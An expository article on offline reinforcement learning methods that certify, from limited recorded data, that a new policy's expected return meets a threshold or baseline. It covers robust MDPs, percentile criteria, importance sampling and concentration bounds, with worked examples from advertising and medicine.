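# Reinforcement learning policies with high-confidence return guarantees from limited data

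## What a high-confidence return guarantee says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions, such as which dose to give a patient at each visit or which advertisement to show a customer on each page. A policy is a rule for making those decisions. A program usually improves its policy by trial and error. *More for Less* (2023) defines offline reinforcement learning as producing a new policy from a fixed dataset of past interactions, without any further interaction. A high-confidence return guarantee is a statement, made before such a policy is first used, that its average result will reach a specified level with a probability the user chose in advance.

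Running the new policy would be the simplest way to check it, but a bad treatment rule can injure patients, and clinical outcomes may take years to appear (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019, *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*). In marketing, a bad policy loses money for as long as it runs, and the manager responsible usually won't allow an untested policy without some assurance about how it compares with the current one (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016, *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*).

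### Policies, runs and recorded data

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each step, and a transition function P, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s.

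In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, for example, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) trained an advertising simulator on records from a Fortune 50 company's website. The state is a list of 31 numbers describing a visitor, and the action is a choice between two classes of advertisement. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and a run ends after at most 20 decisions. If the policy picks each class half the time, only about 0.38% of decisions earn a click, so most runs contain no clicks. A hundred recorded runs would therefore provide very little information about which policy is better.

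One recorded run, with its states, actions and rewards in order, is a trajectory. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᴸ⁻¹r_L

Here L is the number of decisions and γ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps later counts for about 60% as much as an immediate one. The advertising problem uses γ = 1, so every click counts equally. Many authors rescale the return to lie between 0 and 1. The performance of a policy, ρ(π), is its expected return, the average over all the runs the policy could produce.

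The behavior policy is the policy that generated the recorded data. In a hospital, it would be whatever rule the doctors were in effect following. The baseline policy π_b is the policy now in use, and a new policy must not perform worse than it. The behavior and baseline policies are often the same. The dataset D consists of n trajectories from the behavior policy, and the algorithm can learn about the environment only from D.

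The guarantee holds only if states, rewards and transition probabilities stay the same between the recorded runs and the later ones, an assumption Thomas (2015) states in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If a bacterium has become resistant to a drug since doctors collected the records, a method that relies on those records will overestimate how well the drug works, and the stated confidence does not account for that error.

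### Two forms of guarantee

Write A(D) for the policy that an algorithm A produces from the dataset D. In the threshold form of the guarantee, the user picks a performance level ρ₋ and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must satisfy

Pr( ρ(A(D)) ≥ ρ₋ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With returns between 0 and 1, a user might ask for ρ₋ = 0.6 and δ = 0.05. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) bases its algorithm on this form of guarantee, which is still in use. For example, *Hi-CoLA* (2026), a method for controlling flexible-route public transport, describes its output as a "deploy-or-not certificate against a baseline".

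The baseline form replaces the fixed number with the performance of an existing policy, less a slack ζ:

Pr( ρ(A(D)) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is the usual meaning of safe policy improvement. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) calls ζ the admissible performance loss, which is an accurate name, because for any ζ above zero the "improved" policy may be somewhat worse than the old one. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point. The size of ζ matters as much as that of δ, because if returns run from 0 to 1, every policy meets the guarantee with ζ = 1.

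The two forms coincide when ρ₋ = ρ(π_b) and ζ = 0, but they require different inputs from the user. The threshold form requires a number, and if that number is meant to be the baseline's performance, it is normally estimated from the same limited records. The baseline form requires the baseline policy itself or an estimate of it. Laroche and colleagues consider this requirement more natural, since the goal is to improve a policy already in use. The threshold form, however, lets a user for whom switching policies is expensive demand performance well above the present level.

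If the data are too few to support any policy at the requested level, the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues returns "No Solution Found", and the user keeps the present policy or collects more data. The threshold formula therefore means, more precisely, that the probability that the algorithm returns a policy with performance below ρ₋ is at most δ, so returning no policy counts as a success. In the baseline form, an algorithm can return the baseline instead, which trivially meets the guarantee.

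The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − δ, the whole procedure returns either no policy or one that reaches ρ₋. It does not imply that a policy, once returned, reaches ρ₋ with confidence 1 − δ. Thomas shows this with an algorithm that ignores the data, returning "No Solution Found" with probability 1 − δ and some policy otherwise. If the user sets ρ₋ higher than any policy can reach, every policy this algorithm returns is bad, yet it satisfies the guarantee because it returns a policy with probability only δ. An algorithm that never returns a policy also satisfies the guarantee but is useless, so experimental papers have to report how often a method returns a policy as well as how often it errs.

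Neither form guarantees a near-optimal policy. Some reinforcement learning algorithms do, but they need far more data. Thomas cites one that needs roughly 10¹⁷ time steps on a small grid problem, where his own methods find a high-confidence improvement after roughly 10³.

### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

Without a guarantee, the obvious procedure is to estimate each candidate policy's performance from the data and choose the one with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate will be higher than the policy's true performance, even if each separate estimate is unbiased.

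Suppose that twenty policies each have a true success rate of 0.5 and are each tested in ten trials. The highest observed success rate among them will average about 0.79. Any given policy has only a 5.5% chance of succeeding at least eight times, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is about 68%. Choosing the policy with the highest observed rate then selects one that did well by luck and will still succeed only half the time in use.

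Smith and Winkler (2006) gave the effect its name in decision analysis in *The optimizer's curse*. Their simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three alternatives that all have a true value of zero. The errors in their estimates are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the alternative with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 on average.

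Reinforcement learning offers far more than three alternatives. On a four-by-four grid with four possible moves in each square, there are more than four billion policies that assign one move to every square. Their estimated returns all come from the same data, so they are far from independent, and the bias does not grow as it would with four billion separate experiments. Even so, a search over them favors the policy whose return is most overestimated by chance. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, stress that small errors in estimated transition probabilities also accumulate from one decision to the next. Petrik and colleagues accordingly find no assurance that the best policy for an estimated model is even as good as the baseline.

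Replacing each policy's estimate with a lower confidence bound does not fix this. Such a bound is a number computed from the data that lies below the true performance with probability at least 1 − δ. For a policy that succeeded in nine of ten trials, the standard 95% lower bound is about 0.61. If a single policy has a true success rate of 0.5, its bound is too high only after nine or ten successes, which happens about 1% of the time, well within the permitted 5%. But if an analyst computes the bound for all twenty policies and keeps the highest, that bound is too high about 19% of the time. Thomas found the same problem in preliminary experiments, where using one dataset both to choose a policy and to test it produced error rates well above δ.

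The formulas above contain A(D) instead of some fixed π because the probability has to account for both the search for the policy and the estimate of its performance.

### What the probability refers to

δ concerns only uncertainty about the true transition probabilities, which Laroche and colleagues call parametric uncertainty and which more data reduces. These problems also involve internal uncertainty, the chance within a single run, which no amount of data removes. For example, even someone who knew the MDP exactly could not predict whether the next visitor will click. The performance ρ(π) already averages over this chance. Chance within the past runs still matters, because an unlucky set of records is what misleads the algorithm.

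A guarantee on expected return therefore does not bound the return of the next run. Let the return be 1 if a patient recovers and 0 if not, and suppose that a treatment policy carries a guarantee of ρ(π) ≥ 0.8 with δ = 0.05. The 5% is the risk that the procedure chooses a policy whose long-run recovery rate is below 0.8, not the share of patients who fail to recover, which may be 20% even when the guarantee holds. If the return also measured partial recovery, a policy that gave every patient a return of 0.8 would have the same expected return as one that cured four patients in five and did nothing for the fifth. Brunskill (2019), in *Lecture 15* of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, lists performance on a single trajectory as a separate problem with its own literature. Excluding particular actions or states requires a direct restriction, such as the kind of shield that *Robust Probabilistic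 Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds to safe policy improvement.

On the frequentist reading of "with probability 1 − δ", the dataset is random and the environment is fixed, though unknown. If the hospital collected its records many times under the same conditions and ran the algorithm on each set, the algorithm would return a policy below the required level in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions. Once the hospital has its actual records, nothing random is left. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who computes a 95% lower bound of 0.8 on a new policy's performance. She may report that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound, but not that the performance is at least 0.8 with probability 0.95, because the performance either is at least 0.8 or is not.

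The Bayesian reading permits the second report. Here the dataset is fixed and the model is random: the analyst starts from a prior distribution over transition functions and updates it on D, and the probability runs over the models that result. Writing ρ(π, P) for the performance of π if the transition function is P, the requirement becomes

Pr( ρ(π, P) ≥ y | D ) ≥ 1 − δ,

and the aim is to find the policy that allows the highest level y. This is the percentile criterion, which the field takes from Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. Setting δ = 0.5 would maximize the median over plausible models, and δ = 0 the worst case. The user does not fix the level beforehand but receives it with the policy, and can decline if it is too low.

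For the policy with nine successes in ten, the readings give different 95% bounds on the success rate. The frequentist bound was 0.61. The Bayesian bound is 0.64 if the analyst starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, and 0.52 if the prior carries the weight of five earlier successes and five earlier failures.

A Bayesian analysis depends on a prior, but it avoids the optimizer's curse if that prior is right. If previous experience suggests that most policies succeed about half the time, the update pulls a lucky score of nine in ten back toward 0.5, however many other policies it beat. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of adjustment as the remedy. If the prior is wrong, the protection is lost, and the share of misleading datasets may be well above δ.

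Behzadian and colleagues similarly note that the frequentist guarantee needs no prior but, without a good one, may need an excessive amount of data to be useful. They compared the Bayesian and frequentist guarantees on RiverSwim, a standard test problem with six states and two actions, using the usual ambiguity sets (sets of transition models still plausible given the data) and δ = 0.05. The guaranteed return fell short of the best return in the average model by 60% under the Bayesian guarantee and by 80% under the frequentist one.

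Authors do not always make clear which reading they intend. Laroche and colleagues class their own bounds as Bayesian and bounds based on importance weights as frequentist. Importance weights re-weight each recorded run by how much more or less likely the new policy was to produce its actions than the policy that collected the data. Two methods with 95% guarantees may therefore guarantee different things, and a comparison of how much return each gives up has to allow for that.

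## Planning for the worst plausible model, 2005 to 2010

The oldest methods build a model of the environment from the records and then plan within it. Suppose the data contain n(s,a) visits to state s in which the behavior policy took action a, and that n(s,a,s′) of these led to state s′. The usual estimate of the transition probability is the observed fraction:

P̂(s′|s,a) = n(s,a,s′) / n(s,a).

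If six of ten visits lead to one state and four to another, the estimated transition probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The true probabilities could easily be equal, since a fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses 38% of the time.

Small errors of this kind add up over a long run. Suppose a machine earns 1 a day, up to and including the day it breaks down, and has a 0.02 probability of breaking down each day. It earns 50 on average. An analyst who sees one breakdown in 100 days of records, instead of the expected two, will estimate the probability at 0.01 and the average earnings at 100, twice the true average.

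Petrik and colleagues bound the damage in general. They measure the error in each estimated distribution by its L1 distance from the true one, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities (0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 for the machine). If no state and action has an error above e, and no reward is larger than R in size, then the best policy for the estimated model falls short of the truly best policy by at most

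2γRe / (1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how large returns can be, and the other reflects how many steps the error can affect. With γ = 0.95, the bound is 760Re. Returns must lie between −20R and 20R, so the bound is uninformative once e exceeds about 0.053.

### The robust objective

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single estimated model with an ambiguity set 𝒫 and looks for the policy whose worst case over the set is best:

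max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of ρ(π, P).

This can be read as a game in which the planner picks a policy and an adversary, having seen it, picks the transition function that gives it the lowest return. Satia and Lave had studied such problems in 1973, but without a way to construct the set of transition functions from data. Iyengar supplied one in *Robust dynamic programming*, a 2002 report that became a journal article in 2005, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) independently did so in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*.

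For an arbitrary set the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. The difficulty comes from sets that tie together the probabilities in different states. With such a set, an MDP can represent a logical formula made of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions, such as "x₁ is true" or "x₂ is false". Each run starts at a random clause and checks its three conditions in turn. The run ends with reward 0 at the first condition that holds, or with reward 1 if none does. The unknown transition probabilities encode the truth values, so x₁ controls the transitions in every state where it appears. The worst-case return is 0 exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies the whole formula, and deciding whether one exists is a standard NP-hard problem. This MDP has no choice of actions, so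 even evaluating one fixed policy is hard.

Rectangularity removes the ties by defining a separate set 𝒫(s,a) for each state and action and letting the adversary combine any member of one with any member of another. In the example, x₁ could then be true in one clause and false in the next. The adversary could satisfy each clause separately, so the worst-case return would be 0 for every formula. This makes the problem easy to solve, but it also admits inconsistent models.

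With a rectangular set, the planner can work state by state. Let v(s) be the worst-case return from state s onward. The robust Bellman update is

v(s) ← max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s,a,s′) + γv(s′) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′. The ordinary Bellman update, the basic step of dynamic programming, is the same without the minimum. Iyengar proves that each sweep of the robust update over all states shrinks the largest error in v by at least the factor γ, so repeated sweeps converge to a unique answer. With γ = 0.95, ninety sweeps reduce the error a hundredfold.

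Suppose that an action leads to one of two states, worth 10 and 0 with reward and discount included, and that the estimated probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The ordinary update gives a value of 6. Let 𝒫(s,a) contain every distribution within L1 distance 0.2 of the estimate. Moving probability m from one state to the other creates an L1 distance of 2m, so the adversary can move at most 0.1. The worst model has probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, which lowers the value to 5. With more than two next states, the adversary moves probability equal to half the radius to the lowest-valued state, taking it from the highest-valued states first.

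A second action has estimates of 0.53 and 0.47. Its radius is only 0.02 because the data contain many more examples of it. Its ordinary value is 5.3 and its worst-case value is 5.2. The ordinary update chooses the first action, while the robust update chooses the second.

Robust planning takes little extra computation. Iyengar reports that, for several kinds of uncertainty set, computation grows by a factor that is typically logarithmic in the number of states, and credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with obtaining these results first. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) say that robustness adds practically no computation. Iyengar objects that they did not recognize rectangularity as the condition that makes the update correct.

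Rectangularity also lets the adversary pick a different distribution each time a run returns to the same state and action, although the real probabilities are fixed. Iyengar shows that this does not change the value of a stationary policy, which applies the same rule at every step, because the adversary's best response to such a policy is fixed. But a policy that learned during the run could do better against a fixed adversary than any stationary policy.

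### How large the set has to be

The radius of 0.2 in the example was arbitrary. To support a guarantee, it has to come from the data, and the usual source is Weissman's inequality. For a distribution over S states estimated from n independent draws,

Pr( ‖P̂ − P‖₁ ≥ ε ) ≤ (2^S − 2) · e^(−nε²/2).

The L1 distance is twice the largest amount by which the observed frequency of any group of states exceeds its true probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, the excess for any one group reaches ε/2 with probability at most e^(−nε²/2). There are 2^S − 2 groups to consider, excluding the empty group and the group of all states.

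The last step uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. A second union bound covers the whole model. With S states and A actions there are SA distributions to estimate, so each may fail with probability δ/(SA). Setting the right-hand side equal to that and solving for ε gives the radius

ψ(s,a) = √( (2/n(s,a)) · ln( SA(2^S − 2)/δ ) ).

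The radius shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so halving it takes four times the data. The radius also grows roughly with the square root of the number of states, because ln 2^S is about 0.69S. For six states, two actions and δ = 0.05, the size of the RiverSwim problem, 100 visits to a state-action pair give a radius of 0.44. A radius of 0.2 requires 481 visits to each of the twelve pairs. With four visits or fewer, the radius exceeds 2, the largest possible L1 distance, so the set contains every distribution and the update assumes that the action leads straight to the worst state. With 100 states and four actions, a radius of 0.2 requires about 3,900 visits to each of 400 pairs, or about 1.6 million recorded transitions.

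Weissman's inequality assumes that n is fixed in advance. In recorded trajectories the number of visits is random, so a strict proof has to account for that, for example with a further union bound over the possible counts.

Iyengar instead measures distance by relative entropy, D(p‖P̂) = Σ p(s′) ln( p(s′)/P̂(s′) ), and includes every p for which it is at most F⁻¹(ω)/(2n). Here ω is the confidence wanted for one state and action, and F⁻¹(ω) is the ω-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. These sets are usually smaller than Weissman's. In the hand-worked example, with two possible next states, a Weissman radius of 0.2 at 95% confidence corresponds to 185 visits. With the same number of visits, the relative-entropy set allows the better state's probability to fall only to 0.53, giving a value of 5.3 instead of 5. But the chi-squared formula is an approximation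 that is exact only in the limit of large n, so with few data the true confidence may be lower than ω.

### Why the robust value is a valid lower bound

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) combines the two steps into one procedure. It uses the recorded history to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, then finds the policy with the best worst-case return over that region. A short proof shows that, with at least the chosen probability, the policy's true return is no lower than this worst case.

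Let P* be the true transition function, and suppose that 𝒫 contains it with probability at least 1 − δ. Let π̂ be the policy that robust planning returns, and let ρ̂ be its worst-case performance, the minimum of ρ(π̂, P) over P in 𝒫. If P* is in 𝒫, the minimum includes P*, so ρ̂ ≤ ρ(π̂, P*). This inequality therefore holds with probability at least 1 − δ, so ρ̂ is a lower confidence bound on the true performance of π̂.

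The argument does not depend on how the algorithm chose π̂. If P* is in the set, every policy's worst-case value is no higher than its true performance. The bound can therefore fail only when P* is outside the set, and searching through billions of policies does not make that more likely. Choosing the highest of twenty separate lower bounds did raise the chance of failure, because each bound could fail on its own.

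Behzadian and colleagues point out that the proof requires only containment, not rectangularity or a union bound. The proof also works under both frequentist and Bayesian interpretations of the probability.

### The percentile criterion

Containment makes ρ̂ a valid bound, but a tighter one may exist. The bound is usually compared with Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion, which is the highest y for which some policy satisfies Pr( ρ(π, P) ≥ y | D ) ≥ 1 − δ. For a fixed policy, the best y is the δ-quantile of its performance over the plausible models.

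Delage and Mannor show that the difficulty of the problem depends on what is uncertain. Even when the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain, the problem is NP-hard for general reward distributions, but it is tractable if the rewards are jointly normal. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey Mannor co-wrote, summarizes these results.

The normal case is easy because a policy's performance is a weighted sum of the rewards, ρ = Σ u(s,a) r(s,a), where u(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. A weighted sum of jointly normal variables is normal. If the rewards have means μ and covariance matrix Σ_r, the level the policy can guarantee is

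y = uᵀμ − z √(uᵀΣ_r u),

with z = 1.645 for δ = 0.05. The possible values of u satisfy linear constraints, and for δ below one half this is a second-order cone program, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently.

The solution may be a randomized policy. Suppose an analyst faces one decision between two actions. The analyst believes the first action's average reward is 10, with standard deviation 4, and the second's is 8, with standard deviation 1, and treats the errors in these estimates as independent. The first action alone guarantees 3.4 and the second 6.4. Taking the first action one time in ten and the second otherwise guarantees 6.6, because the two errors partly cancel. By contrast, Iyengar proves that a deterministic policy is always good enough in a rectangular robust MDP.

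When the transition probabilities are uncertain, as they normally are with limited records, the general problem is NP-hard. Delage and Mannor instead use a second-order approximation, which corrects the performance in the average model for the spread of plausible models around it. The resulting policy is within order 1/√(δN*) of the best, where N* is the smallest number of recorded transitions for any state and action. This bound gives the rate at which the loss shrinks with more data, but not a certified return for a particular dataset.

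Their test problem is a factory with many machines, all following the same MDP. Random variation largely averages out across the machines, leaving the error in the model. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) uses a version with eight stages of wear and two repair states. A machine earns 20 per period in the first seven stages, nothing in the eighth, 18 during a normal repair and 10 during a long one, and the discount factor is 0.8. The best policy for the estimated model performed worse even when the true transition probabilities differed only slightly from the estimates.

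*Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) repeated the factory experiment with rewards estimated from data. A model that weighed both expected and worst-case performance did at least as well as the percentile model on every measure.

### Where the excess caution comes from

If 𝒫 contains P* with probability 1 − δ, then ρ̂ is a valid bound, but ρ̂ can be valid even if 𝒫 contains P* far less often. When P* falls outside 𝒫, the bound still holds if the policy's return under P* is at least ρ̂. A set built to contain P* with probability 1 − δ has to cover such cases too, which makes it larger than the guarantee requires.

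*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which a single action leads to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The analyst's mean estimates of their probabilities are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, from a Dirichlet distribution (the standard Bayesian distribution over sets of probabilities) with parameters 10, 10 and 1. For δ = 0.2, the L1 set needs a radius of 0.277, so the adversary can raise the probability of the bad state from 0.04 to 0.18, which lowers the guaranteed return to 0.025.

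The true percentile is much higher. The return depends only on the probability of the bad state, which is below 0.077 with probability 0.8, so the return is at least 0.25 − 1.25 × 0.077, or about 0.15, with the same probability. (Lobo and colleagues report 0.17.) The set is so large mainly because it must cover errors in how the remaining probability divides between the first two states, which are the largest errors but don't affect the return.

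Rectangularity adds more caution, because the adversary can make every state as bad as its set allows at the same time. Suppose each run passes once through ten states, and the analyst's uncertainties about each state's contribution to the return are independent and normal with standard deviation 1. The total then has a standard deviation of 3.2, so with δ = 0.05 the percentile criterion guarantees 5.2 less than the expected total. A rectangular set with a union bound allows each state a failure probability of 0.005. The worst case is then a shortfall of 2.58 in all ten states at once, which puts the guarantee 25.8 below the expected total, even if the sets cover only errors in the harmful direction. Later methods reshape the sets, replace them with an update based on quantiles (value-at-risk), or compare each policy with the baseline inside the same model.

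Excess caution can change which policy a planner chooses, as well as the return it guarantees. In the hand-worked update, the robust planner chose the second action, with a worst case of 5.2, over the first, with a worst case of 5. Those radii correspond to 185 visits for the first action and about 18,400 for the second. Calculated directly with the normal approximation, the returns guaranteed with 95% confidence are 5.4 for the first action and 5.2 for the second. The first action is better both on average and at the required confidence, and the planner did not choose it only because its uncertainty set is too large.

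## Bounding a new policy's return from old data, 2000 to 2015

An ambiguity set has to cover errors in every transition probability, and it grows with the number of states. A user who already has a candidate policy needs only a lower confidence bound on that policy's performance. Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's performance from data that a different policy generated, and it can do so without a model of the environment. The calculation then doesn't depend on the number of states, which helps in problems like the advertising one, where almost no state occurs twice.

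### Re-weighting the recorded runs

The evaluation policy, π_e, is the one whose performance we want to estimate. The recorded runs come from the behavior policy, π_b, so runs typical of π_e may be rare among them. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving more weight to runs that π_e is more likely than π_b to produce. It was already a classical statistical technique when Precup, Sutton and Singh analyzed its use in reinforcement learning in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2000). They wanted a program to learn about many policies from one stream of experience, and they gave no confidence bounds.

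The probability that a policy π produces a trajectory τ is

Pr(τ|π) = d(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · P(s₃|s₂,a₂) · … · π(a_L|s_L),

where d is the distribution of starting states. (Random rewards add further factors that do not depend on the policy.) Dividing this expression for π_e by the same expression for π_b cancels everything except the action probabilities:

w(τ) = Pr(τ|π_e) / Pr(τ|π_b) = [π_e(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁)] · … · [π_e(a_L|s_L)/π_b(a_L|s_L)].

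This ratio is the importance weight, w(τ). Anyone who knows both policies can compute it exactly without knowing P. The importance-weighted return of a run is X = w(τ)G(τ), and the average of X over the n recorded runs estimates ρ(π_e).

Suppose a hospital randomly gives drug A to 90% of patients and drug B to the other 10%. The new policy would give A to 20% and B to 80%. Each patient who received A has weight 0.2/0.9 = 0.222, and each who received B has weight 0.8/0.1 = 8. If 45 of 90 patients recover on A and 7 of 10 on B, the estimated recovery rate under the new policy is (45 × 0.222 + 7 × 8)/100 = 0.66. One more recovery on B would have raised the estimate by 0.08, and one more on A by only 0.002.

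The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the datasets π_b could produce equals the true performance. The proof takes one line, because the probability under π_b cancels the denominator of the weight:

E[X] = Σ Pr(τ|π_b) · [Pr(τ|π_e)/Pr(τ|π_b)] · G(τ) = Σ Pr(τ|π_e) G(τ) = ρ(π_e),

where the sums run over all trajectories.

The calculation requires the exact probabilities with which the behavior policy chose its actions. Software that picks advertisements at random can record these probabilities, but doctors normally do not. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, lists two further conditions for interpreting the result causally. Consistency means that the observed outcome is the one that would follow from the recorded actions. Sequential exchangeability means, roughly, that given the recorded history, the choice of action does not depend on anything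 else that affects the outcome. This condition fails if doctors gave B mainly to patients who looked sicker in ways nobody recorded.

Precup and colleagues also proposed a refinement, the per-decision estimator, which weights each reward separately. A reward at step 3 cannot depend on later actions, so its weight needs only the first three ratios. This estimator is also unbiased, and it usually varies less.

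### Actions missing from the records

The proof of unbiasedness assumes that π_b can produce every run that π_e can. Precup and colleagues guaranteed this by requiring the behavior policy to take every action in every state with positive probability. Many policies in use do not meet that condition. For example, a company's existing rule may always show the same advertisement to the same kind of visitor.

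If π_b can never produce some of π_e's runs, the sum above covers only the runs that it can produce. When returns are never negative, the missing terms can only be zero or positive, so

E[X] = Σ over τ with Pr(τ|π_b) > 0 of Pr(τ|π_e) G(τ) ≤ ρ(π_e).

The estimate is then too low on average, so a lower confidence bound on E[X] is also a lower confidence bound on ρ(π_e). Thomas and colleagues prove this in an appendix to *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. In the hospital example, suppose the true recovery rates are 0.5 on A and 0.7 on B, but the hospital has never used B. Every recorded patient has weight 0.2/1 = 0.2, so the estimate averages 0.10, while the new policy's true performance is 0.66. This amounts to assuming that nobody recovers on B. The resulting bound is valid but much too low to justify a switch.

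Returns must be nonnegative here. If B harmed patients and had a return of −1, leaving it out would make the new policy look better than it is. Rescaling returns to between 0 and 1 before weighting them removes the problem.

A popular variant, weighted importance sampling, lacks this protection. It divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which introduces some bias but keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 and makes it far more stable. With no records of B, every return has the same weight of 0.2, which cancels, and the estimate converges to A's recovery rate of 0.5, even if B cured nobody and the true performance were 0.10. Thomas therefore advises against the weighted variant when some actions may be missing.

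### The long upper tail

Importance weights multiply across decisions. If each run consisted of ten choices between A and B with the probabilities above, a run that chose B every time would have a weight of 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion. The new policy would produce such a run 11% of the time, and the old one once in ten billion runs. The variance of the estimate can therefore grow exponentially with the horizon.

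Thomas shows the effect on a small grid problem with runs of up to 100 moves. He evaluated a fairly good policy using 500,000 runs of a random policy. The average importance-weighted return was 0.900, which matches the true performance to three decimal places. But about 70% of the individual values were close to zero, the largest was 68, and the largest possible value was about 9 × 10⁵⁹. With only a few runs, the estimate would usually be far too low and occasionally much too high.

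In a harder comparison on the same grid, the estimate stayed far below the true value of 0.97 even with four million recorded runs. One sequence of moves made up about half of the new policy's runs, but the old policy produced it with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷, so it never appeared in the data. The estimator is still unbiased because its average over all possible datasets includes extremely rare ones in which the estimate is enormous.

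The usual confidence interval, the sample mean plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, is unreliable for such data, for reasons explained in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou et al., 2013). The interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent values is approximately normal. The theorem does not apply if the variance is infinite, and if the variance is finite but very large, the approximation may require more data than is available. The sample variance does not reliably reveal the problem, because it is computed from the same runs and is small whenever those with huge weights happen to be absent.

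### Three concentration inequalities

A concentration inequality bounds how far a sample average is likely to lie from the true mean, for any sample size. Thomas and colleagues compared three such inequalities, each of which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. In each, X₁, …, X_n are independent importance-weighted returns between 0 and b, X̄ is their average, and μ is their true mean.

Hoeffding's inequality gives

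μ ≥ X̄ − b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The margin depends only on the number of runs and on b, the largest possible value, so it is the same whether the observed values are scattered or nearly identical.

The empirical Bernstein inequality, in the version of Maurer and Pontil (2009), also uses the sample variance V:

μ ≥ X̄ − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ).

Here b is divided by n − 1 instead of √n, so its influence disappears much faster as data accumulate.

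Anderson's inequality (1969), with a constant that Massart supplied in 1990, uses every observed value. Sort the values so that z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ … ≤ z_n and set z₀ = 0. Then

μ ≥ z_n − Σ (z_{i+1} − z_i) · min{ 1, i/n + ε }, with ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

where i runs from 0 to n − 1. The reasoning behind it is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share of values below any given point is within ε of the true share, for all points at once. The worst case is that the true distribution has an extra share ε of its values at zero and correspondingly fewer at the top. The formula is therefore equivalent to replacing the largest observations, a share ε of the total, with zeros and averaging again. It contains z_n, the largest value observed, but not b.

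For data without a long tail, the empirical Bernstein inequality can give a much tighter bound than Hoeffding's or Anderson's. For example, if 1% of 100,000 visitors click and the data are unweighted, then b = 1, and the 95% confidence lower bound is below the sample mean by 0.0039 with Hoeffding's inequality, 0.0043 with Anderson's and 0.0009 with the empirical Bernstein inequality. With importance weights, b can be in the billions, and the three inequalities rank differently. Anderson's inequality also requires all the values to come from the same distribution, so it can use data from only one behavior policy, while the other two require only that the values be independent.

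### Cutting off the tail

One remedy is to limit the rare, enormous values that cause the trouble. Bottou and colleagues did this for advertising on Microsoft's Bing search engine by setting a maximum acceptable weight R and replacing every weight above it with zero. All the weights then lie between 0 and R, which makes an empirical Bernstein bound practical.

Replacing weights with zero lowers the estimate by an amount that can be bounded using the weights. Without clipping, importance weights average 1. If the clipped weights average 0.9, then about a tenth of the new policy's behavior lies where the old data are thin. If outcomes lie between 0 and M, that tenth adds between 0 and 0.1M to the true value. Bottou and colleagues report this range separately from ordinary sampling error. More data of the same kind reduces the sampling error, but narrowing the range requires more varied data.

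The experiment covered 22 million pages of search results over five weeks. Thresholds decide which advertisements appear most prominently, and for each page the system multiplied them by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74. The researchers used these records to estimate how changing the thresholds would affect clicks, revenue and the number of prominent advertisements. They also ran a second group of pages with thresholds about 18% lower, and the measured results closely matched the estimates.

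Their guarantee is only approximate because they set R to the fifth-largest weight in the data, while the theory requires choosing R before seeing the data, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Thomas and colleagues independently developed a method that avoids this flaw. It also lowers values above a threshold c to c instead of to zero, so a run with an importance-weighted return of 316 counts as 100 if c = 100.

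Their Theorem 1 combines this truncation with the empirical Bernstein inequality. Let Y_i = min(X_i, c), and let Ȳ and V_Y be the sample mean and variance of these truncated values. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≥ Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( 2V_Y ln(2/δ) / n ).

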